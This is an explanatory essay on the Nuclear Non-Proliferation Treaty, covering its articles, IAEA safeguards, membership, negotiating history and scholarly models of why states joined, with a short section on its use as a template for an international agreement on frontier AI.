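# The bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its use as a model for an AI agreement

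## What did the NPT trade, and between whom?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. The United States and the Soviet Union led the negotiations. Governments began signing the treaty in London, Moscow and Washington on 1 July 1968, and it came into force in March 1970. It has 191 parties. More countries have ratified it than any other arms limitation or disarmament agreement, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs overview *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*.

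The treaty divides its parties into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states, which are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China, may keep nuclear weapons. All the other parties, the non-nuclear states, have promised not to acquire any. On a common reading, they made that promise in exchange for peaceful nuclear technology and for negotiations on disarmament by the five. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet *The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (2024) uses the usual name for this exchange, the "Grand Bargain". United Nations documents tend to use the term "pillars", of which there are three: non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful use. Neither term appears in the treaty, and no clause makes the duties of one class conditional on the conduct of the other.

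### The articles

The official text, UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, consists of a preamble and eleven short articles.

Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. They also promise not to help, encourage or induce any non-nuclear state to make or acquire them. The ban on help covers only non-nuclear states, so the article does not stop one nuclear-weapon state from helping another with its warheads.

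Article II bars non-nuclear states from receiving nuclear weapons or control over them, from making or otherwise acquiring them, and from seeking or accepting help in making them. Articles I and II also cover "other nuclear explosive devices", since a device built to dig a canal would work equally well as a bomb. Research, reactors and uranium enrichment remain lawful because the prohibition starts at manufacture, which the treaty does not define.

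Article III obliges non-nuclear states to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Safeguards apply to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whether imported or produced at home. Each non-nuclear state must conclude a safeguards agreement with the agency. Original parties had to open negotiations within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force and finish within eighteen months of opening them. No party, including the five nuclear-weapon states, may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for producing or processing it, to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards cover the material.

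The first paragraph of Article IV protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", provided that they respect Articles I and II. The drafters worded this as a right that states already had and that the treaty leaves untouched. The second paragraph commits all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Parties that are able to must also help develop nuclear energy elsewhere, with regard for the needs of poorer regions. The article doesn't specify amounts, prices or technologies, so suppliers and buyers can disagree about what is "possible".

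Article V is oddly precise by comparison. It covers peaceful nuclear explosions, which are set off for civilian purposes such as digging a canal or freeing gas. Article II denied non-nuclear states any nuclear explosive device of their own, and Article V offered them the use of other states' devices. The charge was to be as low as possible and exclude research and development costs. Non-nuclear states could obtain the service through an international body in which they had adequate representation, or by direct agreement with a supplier.

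The treaty deals with disarmament in a single sentence, Article VI. Each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and bring about nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament, which would also cover conventional weapons. The obligation applies to all parties, although only five of them have nuclear arsenals. UNODA describes the NPT as the only binding commitment to the goal of disarmament that the nuclear-weapon states have made in a multilateral treaty, but the text commits them to pursue negotiations rather than to disarm.

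The main promises in the exchange differ in how easily they can be checked. Article II is a definite ban, since a state either has a bomb or does not, and inspectors can look for signs that one is being made, such as missing uranium or an undeclared enrichment plant. Article VI has no deadline, schedule of reductions or inspector, and a government can maintain that it is complying for as long as it is willing to talk. Both promises came up at the closing session of the May 2026 review conference (the meeting, normally every five years, at which the parties assess how the treaty is working). According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the American delegate accused Iran of denying access to inspectors and of stockpiling uranium enriched beyond any civilian purpose. Iran's delegate answered that the United States, the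 United Kingdom and France were in manifest violation because they refused to eliminate their arsenals. An inspector with access could test most of the American charge, but nobody has the job of testing the Iranian one, which also rests on a disputed reading of Article VI.

The remaining articles are mostly procedural, but some of the procedures favour the five nuclear-weapon states. Article VII preserves the right of states to set up regional zones free of nuclear weapons. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's Board of Governors, so any one of the five can block a change. The article also provides for review conferences, which may comment on how states are behaving but cannot change the text. The last three, including the one in 2026, ended without an agreed final document.

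Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That was eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature, so the privileged group was already closed when the first government signed. A country that first tests a bomb after the cut-off date does not become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, however large its arsenal.

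Article X lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and to the United Nations Security Council, and must state what the events are. The withdrawing state itself judges whether they are serious enough. Article X also gave the treaty an initial term of 25 years, after which a conference would decide on its future. In May 1995 that conference made the treaty permanent.

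### The IAEA and its inspections

States founded the IAEA in 1957, before the treaty existed, with the basic aim of spreading the benefits of atomic energy (U.S. Department of Energy, 2021). Its statute also authorises it to run safeguards. The agency therefore both promotes nuclear technology and polices it, which suits a treaty that encourages peaceful use and forbids military use.

Policing is necessary because the two uses share materials and equipment. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5 percent uranium-235, and a plant that can enrich to that level can, with more work, produce uranium for a weapon. Reactors also create plutonium in their fuel, which chemical reprocessing can extract for use in a bomb. Mark Hibbs describes a case of misuse in *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (2021), a collection that Squassoni edited. In 1974 India, which has never joined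 the NPT, set off a nuclear explosion using a reactor from Canada and heavy water from the United States, both supplied for peaceful purposes. Hibbs adds that the IAEA has never found a diversion of plutonium for explosives from a power reactor under its safeguards.

A state declares its nuclear material, and the agency compares the declaration with what is there. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 checks in the field across 191 states, took nearly 1,000 samples, kept almost 1,400 cameras running, verified more than 24,000 seals and acquired over 2,800 commercial satellite images. These figures come from a video that the agency showed in November 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

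The IAEA puts more effort into checking some countries than others. For a growing number of states, its analysts identify the routes the country could take to obtain material for a weapon and estimate how long each would take. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) groups these routes by length: two years or less, two to five years, and five years or more. The agency makes its most frequent and intensive checks on short routes and on those that involve highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. A country with one research reactor and no enrichment plant can expect fewer visits than one with a full nuclear fuel industry.

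The two classes of party also differ in what they must open to inspection. Non-nuclear states sign comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all nuclear material on their territory or under their control. The NPT does not require the nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, but each has made what the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements* calls a voluntary offer, in which the state proposes certain facilities and the agency chooses among them. India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the treaty, have agreements that cover only specified facilities and materials.

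A comprehensive agreement alone is better suited to checking what a state has declared than to finding what it has hidden. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement available since 1997, therefore gives inspectors more information and wider access. For 2024, the IAEA counted 182 states with comprehensive agreements in force, 137 of which also had the protocol. For 75 of the states with both, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For 92 others, 31 of them without the protocol, it reached that conclusion only for declared material. It drew no conclusion about the remaining 15, which still relied on an old exemption for countries with little or no nuclear material.

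Other gaps have more to do with politics or delay. In mid-2025, decades after the treaty's deadlines, three non-nuclear parties still had no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. Guinea and Somalia have since brought theirs into force, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) from the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS. More seriously, according to the same statement, the IAEA could reach no conclusion for 2025 about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities, and it could not verify Iran's highly enriched uranium. The agency can report such problems, but governments decide how to respond. An IAEA overview accordingly describes safeguards as an early warning and a trigger for responses by others.

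### Who is in and who is out

The treaty had 57 parties at the end of 1970, by Squassoni's count. The current total of 191 includes the Holy See, Palestine and, more doubtfully, North Korea, as Hiroshima for Peace's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation* explains. North Korea announced its withdrawal in March 1993, suspended the withdrawal, and announced it again in January 2003. The other parties have never agreed on whether it is still a member, so some sources, including the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*, give the total as 190, or 191 with North Korea.

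India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined. South Sudan became independent only in 2011 and has no nuclear weapons. The other three have them, and because of the 1967 date they could join only as non-nuclear states. They would have to eliminate their arsenals and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, according to an NTI tutorial. South Africa gave up its weapons and joined on those terms in 1991.

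Iran may be the next to leave. Its parliament was debating an exit in mid-November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the parliament's national security committee, said parliament was ready to pass a withdrawal law quickly once the country's leadership decided on one, according to *Fars* (2026), a 23 November report in the Russian parliamentary newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta. The leadership had not done so by then.

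Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the five, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 more might acquire them within a decade. Squassoni and her co-author Jennifer Knox write that most observers think the treaty played the pivotal role in preventing that. The comparison with Kennedy's figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a US Defense Department memo from the same year predicted only eight new nuclear powers. The memo also listed cost and lack of military need among the things that might hold countries back, and both would have mattered with or without a treaty.

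### Why the treaty comes up in debates about AI

People who want an international agreement on artificial intelligence often cite the NPT as a model because the starting positions look similar. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Under an agreement to limit such systems, other countries would hold back from building their own, and they would presumably want something in return, such as access to the technology or limits on those already ahead. The effects of AI also cross borders. A medical discovery made with AI can help patients anywhere, and an AI-assisted cyberattack can hit a hospital on another continent. Some proposals use training compute as a rough equivalent of the uranium that inspectors count. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train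 an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Very large amounts of it require data centres full of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. Critics doubt that the similarity goes much deeper, not least because private companies control most frontier AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear weapons in 1968.

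## Why did the United States and the Soviet Union write the treaty together?

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the treaty together because neither wanted more countries to get the bomb. Soviet leaders were particularly anxious to keep it from West Germany. The two countries were adversaries throughout the negotiations, and Soviet delegates complained that the war in Vietnam was getting in the way. Still, the two governments settled most of the text between themselves before presenting it to everyone else. The promises on peaceful use and disarmament that completed the grand bargain came later, mostly because other countries asked for them.

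### From the Irish resolution to two rival drafts

Ireland first raised the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations General Assembly in 1958. Experts then worried less that new countries would build a bomb than that the United States would supply one. A lecture from Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) describes their concern over transfers of American weapons to West Germany and other NATO members under "dual key" arrangements, which would require both the ally and the United States to agree to a launch.

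American officials were unenthusiastic about the Irish idea because it might interfere with such arrangements, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's (2018) declassified history of its work under President Johnson. In 1960 the United States and most of NATO voted against an Irish resolution, although Canada, Denmark, Iceland and Norway joined the Soviet Union in supporting it. A new version won unanimous approval in 1961. It called for an agreement under which nuclear states would keep control of their weapons and of the information needed to make them, and other states would not make or acquire any. These terms are close to Articles I and II of the NPT. In return, non-nuclear states would get only the knowledge that their neighbours had accepted the same restriction.

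The United States and the Soviet Union interpreted the wording they had both voted for differently. American officials thought a ban on giving up "control" would still let them station weapons on allied territory and create a proposed nuclear force under joint NATO ownership, called the multilateral force. Soviet officials thought such a force would give West Germany access to the bomb. In March 1962 Secretary of State Dean Rusk offered Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko a joint declaration against handing over control, and Gromyko objected that German forces under NATO command could still receive nuclear weapons. A year later the Soviet side asked for a ban on even "incidental access".

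In April 1964 Johnson decided to press on with the multilateral force. The following month the arms control agency suggested avoiding the problem by leaving out the ban on transfers and only prohibiting non-nuclear states from making weapons. It warned that if India, Israel or Sweden started to build a bomb, West Germany would feel that it had accepted second-class status by joining the force. China tested its first bomb that October.

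The talks took place mainly in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva. It had five members from NATO, five from the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact and eight nonaligned countries, although France never took part. The American and Soviet delegates chaired it jointly. Attempts to set up working groups had failed, so the co-chairmen did much of the drafting in private meetings.

*The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980), written by a member of Egypt's delegation in Geneva, compares the treaty's successive drafts. The American draft of August 1965 banned the transfer of nuclear weapons to the "national" control of a non-nuclear state. An article in the IAEA Bulletin points out that this still allowed weapons to be supplied to a group of countries. A NATO force might one day have used them by majority vote. The Soviet draft of September ruled out any such force but did not provide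 for inspection. Neither draft contained an article on peaceful use or disarmament.

The General Assembly responded later that year with resolution 2028, which set five principles for the negotiators. The treaty should have no loopholes, and should embody "an acceptable balance" of responsibilities and obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. It should be a step towards general and complete disarmament, have workable provisions to make it effective, and leave states free to set up regional nuclear-free zones. The call for balance gave non-nuclear states a standard to hold the superpowers to. When Italy proposed that non-nuclear states renounce the bomb for a time, some delegates already wanted the nuclear powers to suspend underground tests in return.

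### The NATO force and the inspectors

The deadlock over the multilateral force lasted until the autumn of 1966. That May, the US Senate passed a resolution supporting a non-proliferation agreement without a dissenting vote, and the debate showed that senators would not let American weapons pass to a multilateral force. In September Johnson met the West German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, who seems to have accepted that the force stood in the way of a treaty. On 10 October Johnson and Rusk strongly indicated to Gromyko that they had dropped the force. Shaker considers this the turning point. His main source for what they told Gromyko is a newspaper report, which American officials did not contradict when members of Congress quoted it. The timing supports the report, since by mid-December the United States was showing its allies draft articles that it thought the Soviet Union might accept. Instead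 of the force, the allies got a committee for consultation on nuclear strategy.

The next dispute was over who would inspect civilian nuclear plants. West Germany, Italy and their partners in the European Community already had a joint inspectorate, Euratom, and feared that the IAEA would displace it. Soviet officials replied that Euratom amounted to self-inspection. A later part of the American history, released by the U.S. Department of State (2018), records that the West German and Italian ambassadors both called a September 1967 Soviet compromise discriminatory. Italy also wanted five years to put inspections in place instead of two. Canada was willing to drop its objections if the United States and Britain publicly agreed to inspections of their civilian plants.

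The co-chairmen had to proceed before this dispute was settled, so on 24 August 1967 they submitted separate but identical draft treaties that left the article on inspections blank. The drafts were separate apparently because Soviet officials insisted on equal standing. The Soviet side did not accept wording that let Euratom negotiate with the IAEA on its members' behalf until the morning of 18 January 1968, a few hours before the committee reconvened.

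### What Mexico and Sweden added

The August draft included an article on peaceful use but mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. American officials had wanted to save the peaceful-use article as a later concession, but their Soviet counterparts persuaded them to include it at once, according to *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018), a collection of declassified American documents with commentary.

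Other governments had been asking for more from the nuclear powers. In May 1967 Japan's foreign minister, Takeo Miki, told the American negotiator William Foster that Japan would find it hard to convince non-nuclear countries to join unless the nuclear powers committed to reducing their arsenals and eventually disarming. A State Department planner had warned in April that non-nuclear countries feared "being frozen indefinitely into second class status".

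On 19 September Mexico's ambassador in Geneva, Jorge Castañeda, formally proposed four changes to the draft treaty. Mexico had credibility on the subject because it had led the talks that produced the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which created the first nuclear-free zone in a densely populated region (Wilson Center, *Mexican Leadership in Addressing Nuclear Risks, 1962-1968*). Castañeda called the draft satisfactory on the whole, but said it did not meet the requirement for balance in resolution 2028.

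Castañeda's change to Article IV would have given the nuclear-weapon states a "duty" to promote peaceful nuclear energy, especially in non-nuclear states. The American and Soviet negotiators, Adrian Fisher and Alexei Roshchin, both refused and preferred a Nigerian suggestion that states should "facilitate" peaceful development. Castañeda tried again in October with a clause saying that states able to help "shall contribute". Fisher insisted on the word "cooperate", and the final text commits those states to "co-operate in contributing".

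The United States may have given up little by making this concession. Dane Swango found that American officials still decided whom to help with nuclear technology according to broader American interests, much as they had before the treaty (research discussed in Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, *Forum, No. 8*, 2015).

Mexico also proposed the article on peaceful nuclear explosions. Its draft, in a telegram from the National Security Archive's *The Mexican Amendments*, already included the low charge and the international body that appear in Article V. Mexico also proposed that suppliers should not withhold the service because of "extraneous considerations", a phrase that is not in the final treaty. Neither Fisher nor Roshchin was enthusiastic about the article, but Roshchin thought they should include it because Mexico was trying to help them. They readily accepted Mexico's article on regional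 nuclear-free zones.

Disarmament was harder. Mexico's proposed article would have obliged each nuclear-weapon state to negotiate in good faith, "with all speed and perseverance", on a list of measures: a ban on all nuclear tests, an end to the manufacture of nuclear weapons, and the elimination of existing stockpiles. The American delegation warned that "all speed" might let other countries accuse the nuclear powers at review conferences of failing to meet their obligations. Fisher told his British, Canadian and Italian colleagues that the superpowers could never agree on a list. He also said the United States would have great difficulty endorsing the abolition of nuclear weapons before general disarmament, because NATO relied on them to offset larger Soviet conventional forces.

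American officials would have preferred stronger language in the preamble, but Roshchin argued for an article instead. He said the two countries would be negotiating in Geneva for many years anyway, and saying so in the treaty would do no harm. The American side then asked for a reference to verification. Soviet delegates objected that this might make non-nuclear countries suspicious, when the article was meant to win them over. The negotiators settled on "effective measures". They dropped the list of measures and the demand for speed, and set no dates. They also extended the obligation to every party, although Mexico had meant it only for the nuclear-weapon states.

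Sweden recovered some of this. In February 1968 its delegate, Alva Myrdal, told the committee that the new draft had considerably weakened the obligations on the nuclear powers. She asked for the words "at an early date", for "nuclear" before "disarmament", and for a mention of a complete test ban. The State Department found the requests moderate and accepted them, mainly to win nonaligned support. Soviet negotiators agreed on 10 March, the day before the co-chairmen submitted a joint draft, and the mention of a test ban went into the preamble. Soviet negotiators also accepted regular review conferences, which Japan, Romania, Sweden and Italy had wanted, after first insisting on a single meeting.

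Shaker, who saw the negotiations from outside the superpowers' delegations, calls the improvements in the March draft very meagre compared with the number of proposals. The co-chairmen had refused any change to Articles I, II and III. Burr's documents show why the superpowers made their concessions, but the records are American, and he notes that foreign archives could show how far the changes influenced other governments. India and Brazil had already said in September that Mexico's proposals did not go far enough. On the day Castañeda presented those proposals, Fisher told the committee about American plans for a limited missile defence system. Several nonaligned delegations took this as a sign that the arms race would continue while the treaty restricted them.

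### The vote and the missing guarantee

The superpowers also worked together to keep the treaty's opponents from organising. In 1966 Pakistan had persuaded the General Assembly to call a conference of non-nuclear states, and a preparatory committee recommended holding it in March and April 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union campaigned successfully to postpone the conference until after the treaty opened for signature.

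The General Assembly took up the joint draft in late April. Mexico's president had instructed his delegation to amend the text so that more countries would support it, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum for Presidential Approval* (1968). The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* describes how American officials tried to prevent further Mexican amendments and only partly succeeded. On 31 May the sponsors revised Articles IV and V again to meet developing countries' wishes.

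On 12 June the Assembly approved a resolution commending the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. An earlier version would have gone further and endorsed it. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against, and France, India, Brazil and Burma were among those that abstained. The resolution called for disarmament measures "as soon as possible" after the treaty. This non-binding text thus gave non-nuclear states some of the urgency that the superpowers had kept out of Article VI.

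The non-nuclear states also failed to get binding security guarantees, their other main demand. A country that gave up the bomb could reasonably ask who would defend it against a country that had one, and India had particular reason to ask because it bordered nuclear-armed China. The January draft did not address this. In March the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain offered a Security Council resolution instead of a guarantee in the treaty, and the Council adopted it as resolution 255 on 19 June. The resolution recognised that nuclear aggression against a non-nuclear state, or the threat of it, would require the Council to act immediately. It also welcomed the three governments' declarations that they would provide or support assistance to a non-nuclear party under attack.

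In the declarations, the three countries said they intended to act through the Security Council, where any permanent member could veto action, including one that had carried out the attack. The resolution also did not commit the three to refrain from using nuclear weapons against countries that had none. Ten members of the Council voted for it, and Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstained.

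### Collusion or the German question?

Scholars have long described the treaty either as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on others or as a voluntary exchange. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman combined these views in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), which Maddux, Macdonald and other scholars assess in *Article Review Forum 68* (2017). In Coe and Vaynman's game-theory model, most states would rather do without the bomb than live in a world where many countries have it, so they comply willingly. A few want the bomb regardless, and if nobody stopped them, their neighbours would have less reason to hold back. The superpowers therefore police those few, which is feasible because most countries don't need policing.

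Each superpower needs the other to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Stopping a determined country takes a lot of resources, and a superpower that pressured its own friends while its rival did nothing would bear that burden alone and might lose influence to the rival. Joint pressure is also harder to escape. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* makes this point about more recent cases such as Iran and North Korea, where sanctions do more damage if they cut off several suppliers at once.

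Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers could have pushed for such a treaty in the 1950s, but that each saw advantages in letting certain allies have nuclear weapons until well into the 1960s. They changed their minds because France became a more difficult ally within NATO and China fell out with the Soviet Union. Coe and Vaynman call this cooperation "collusion" because the superpowers reached their understanding privately, sometimes disguised it, and acted against the interests of certain other states.

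The historian Leopoldo Nuti, writing in the same forum, doubts that difficult allies were the main cause. He argues that the Soviet Union's chief concern was Germany all along, and that its quarrel with China mattered mostly because it made a stable Europe more urgent. In explaining American motives, he emphasises the growth of the Soviet arsenal. Sharing nuclear weapons with allies had been a tolerable risk when the Soviet Union could do little damage to American territory, but it became much more dangerous once the Soviet Union could strike back. The crises over Berlin and Cuba made this danger clearer. Nuti therefore sees the treaty as partly a product of the superpowers' wider effort to stabilise the Cold War.

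His evidence includes a remark by a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations, which the historian Balazs Szalontai found. The diplomat said the treaty was "directed against the FRG", meaning West Germany. He said an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension, but a German one would bring the danger of a third world war. When India tested a device in 1974, the Soviet government refrained from criticising it.

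The negotiating record supports Nuti on Soviet motives. Between 1962 and 1966, Gromyko objected mainly to German access to nuclear weapons, and in September 1963 he told the American and British foreign ministers that an agreement would be worthwhile even without China. American motives are harder to separate. Johnson still backed the multilateral force in April 1964, four years after France's first test, so trouble with one nuclear ally had not been enough to change American policy. By the time he gave up the force in 1966, China had also tested a bomb, the Senate had turned against sharing weapons, and the Soviet arsenal had grown. The explanations also overlap, because an ally with its own bomb is a greater danger to a superpower that is open to nuclear attack.

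Whatever its source, the common interest survived the invasion of Czechoslovakia by the Soviet Union and four of its allies in August 1968, seven weeks after the treaty opened for signature. Richard Nixon, then a candidate for president, called on the Senate to delay its consent to the treaty. The Soviet government later claimed a right to intervene by force in West Germany. Nixon still disapproved of the invasion when he took office, but he decided to go ahead with the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union ratified it on the same day, 24 November 1969.

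## Did states join for the benefits or under pressure?

The superpowers' common interest explains why they wrote the treaty, but not why more than 180 other countries agreed to do without the bomb. Some gave up little, since they could not build a bomb and had no enemy to use it on. Others could have built one within a few years. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, sorts the scholarly explanations into five groups: national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits that depend on the treaty, and domestic politics. He thinks research has not yet settled which is right, and that several causes may work together.

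### Why a country might sign

The argument that states joined for the treaty's benefits is strongest for countries that could have built a bomb but preferred that nobody nearby had one. In 1963 Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that his country could develop nuclear weapons "rather quickly and quite easily". He said Sweden did not want to, but that its decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. He hoped an agreement between the great powers would spare his government the choice. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier, 2008) counts Sweden among the countries for which the treaty's terms were reason enough to join. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) instead lists it among the countries that American policy coerced or persuaded into dropping a nuclear programme.

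A country with a nuclear-armed enemy needs more protection than its neighbours' signatures on the treaty can provide. A superpower's promise to defend it can provide much of the security that a bomb would, at far lower cost. On this explanation, most NATO members signed because they already had American protection, and most East European countries because they had Soviet protection. The superpowers also offered other inducements. Verdier mentions American financial help for Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan after the Soviet Union broke up, and American assurances to Egypt that Israel would not "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. When the United States weakened its guarantee to South Korea, South Korea began a nuclear programme with possible military uses, according to scholarship reviewed in *Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers*.

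Dependence also exposes a country to threats. An ally that relies on a superpower for its defence, export markets or reactor fuel could lose them by building a bomb. The superpower may never need to carry out the threat, and the ally has good reason to present its decision as voluntary. Pressure could therefore explain more signatures than the public record suggests.

A simpler view is that most members never wanted the bomb. Verdier says that Saint Lucia, for example, would stay non-nuclear even if it had to pay to do so. He names Mexico, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia, Senegal and Morocco among the countries that ratified quickly. They were at peace with their neighbours and had little ambition to develop nuclear energy. Signing gave them access to American fuel for research reactors, but he thinks they would probably have signed for much less.

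### Verdier's contract model

Verdier fits all these explanations into one model. He treats the superpowers as a buyer and other states as sellers of their right to build nuclear weapons. The sellers come in pairs of local rivals, such as Brazil and Argentina. A bomb costs c. If neither state in a pair builds one, both get zero. If only one builds, it gains z at its rival's expense, so it gets z − c and the rival gets −z. The size of z measures how intense the rivalry is. If both build, neither gains an advantage and each gets −c.

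Whatever its rival does, a state does better by z − c if it builds. If the rival abstains, building takes it from zero to z − c. If the rival builds, it goes from −z to −c. Where z is larger than c, both states therefore have a reason to build, although both would be better off if neither did. The superpowers can change this by offering a payment a to states that join the treaty and threatening a sanction d against those that stay out. A state joins if the two together at least match what it would gain from a bomb:

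a + d ≥ z − c, or a ≥ z − c − d

Suppose a bomb costs 2 and the sanction is 1. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and Verdier does not estimate such values for real countries.

| Rivalry (z) | Gain from a bomb (z − c) | Payment needed to join (a) | Penalty needed to deter cheating (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 7 | 6 | 8 |

A treaty normally offers every member the same terms. To bring in all three states with one offer, the superpowers would have to give each of them 6, for a total of 18. Separate deals would require 0, 2 and 6, or 8 in total. The uniform offer therefore gives two of the states a combined 10 more than they needed to sign.

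The drawback of separate deals is that each one has to be negotiated. If every negotiation costs 3, a single generous treaty costs 21 and three separate deals cost 17. The superpowers could instead offer every state 2 in a treaty and give the most reluctant state another 4 in a private agreement. That takes two negotiations and costs 16 in total. Verdier uses this reasoning to explain why a treaty with identical terms for all non-nuclear states exists alongside security guarantees for some of them.

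Bringing some states into the treaty costs the superpowers more than it is worth to them. In the example, including the most reluctant state adds 9 to their costs, with 6 in payments and 3 for an extra negotiation. If they value its restraint at only 7, they do better to leave it out, provided that punishing it costs them less than 2. They have to punish it because the threat of a sanction limits what the other two states demand. Without that threat, those states would want 1 and 3 instead of 0 and 2. Verdier puts India in this position. It asked for nuclear disarmament, which was more than the superpowers would concede.

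A state that has joined may still cheat. If it builds a bomb in secret, it keeps the payment when nobody notices and suffers a penalty s when somebody does. Where q is the chance of escaping detection, the state complies only if

a ≥ (z − c)/(1 − q) − s

The last column of the table assumes that inspectors catch half of all cheats and that each state receives just enough to persuade it to join. The penalty needed to deter cheating rises with the intensity of the rivalry. It must also be harsher when the sanction against outsiders is harsher, because that sanction brings in members with stronger reasons to cheat.

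### What the membership data show

Verdier tested the model against how quickly 157 countries ratified the treaty. By 2002, when his data end, 151 had done so. A country in a long-running military rivalry with a neighbour was 41 percent less likely to ratify at any given time than a similar country without one. A defence guarantee from a superpower raised the ratification rate by 71 percent, while a large increase in American aid (one standard deviation) raised it by only 4 percent. Richer and more populous countries ratified more slowly, as the model predicts for countries that can more easily afford a bomb. The number of existing members had no noticeable effect, which counts against the idea that countries joined to conform.

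Neither guarantees nor rivalry had a statistically significant effect until Verdier treated Latin America separately. Members of the Rio Pact, an alliance between the United States and Latin American countries, ratified at a rate 57 percent lower than comparable countries. To explain this, Verdier suggests only that the region has a love-hate relationship with the United States. The result for guarantees also has more than one possible explanation. NATO is almost twenty years older than the treaty, so its members may have signed quickly because they already felt safe, without the United States having to offer anything new.

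Verdier also found that countries ratified at about half the usual rate between 1977 and 1991. He blames a breakdown in cooperation among the countries that sold nuclear technology. The main exporters had founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's 1974 nuclear explosion to coordinate limits on their sales, but they soon fell out, and the group did not meet for thirteen years. France, West Germany and others were willing to build enrichment and reprocessing plants abroad, so a country had less to lose by staying outside the treaty.

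Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, similarly argues that competition between suppliers helps nuclear weapons to spread, and that the United States and the Soviet Union limited that spread by blocking sales. The Nuclear Suppliers Group resumed work in the early 1990s and ratifications of the treaty increased, with South Africa, Argentina and Brazil among the states that joined. But the Cold War was ending at the same time, and Verdier's figures cannot show how much each contributed to the increase.

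### Pressure on allies

Three American allies that had held out, Italy, Japan and South Korea, ratified within about two years of India's test. *The Smiling Buddha effect*, a history that draws on diplomatic telegrams, argues that they did so because the United States and Canada, India's former suppliers, threatened to withhold nuclear technology and materials until they ratified. West Germany ratified in the same period, but its parliament had approved the treaty before the test.

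South Korea had the most obvious reason to want a bomb. President Park Chung-hee began exploring a weapons programme after the United States withdrew some of its troops. The Korea Economic Institute (2026) recounts that the United States used continued technical cooperation as leverage and that South Korea joined the treaty in 1975. But *Bringing Seoul into the Non-Proliferation Regime* (Jang, 2017) found that the decisive pressure came from Canada, which was negotiating to sell South Korea a reactor. Records show that by early March 1975, before the United States applied much pressure, the South Korean government had agreed internally to ratify.

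The United States pressed harder over a French plant for extracting plutonium, which South Korea planned to buy. It threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for an American reactor under construction, and promised to keep its forces in South Korea. The sale fell through. The dispute continued into 1976, so joining the treaty had not by itself ended American worries. The promise of troops also makes it hard to say whether South Korea gave up the plant for a benefit or under pressure. Hal Brands, writing in the forum by Maddux and Macdonald, wonders how much the American security guarantee itself restrains countries like South Korea and West Germany, and how much depends on the American soldiers stationed there.

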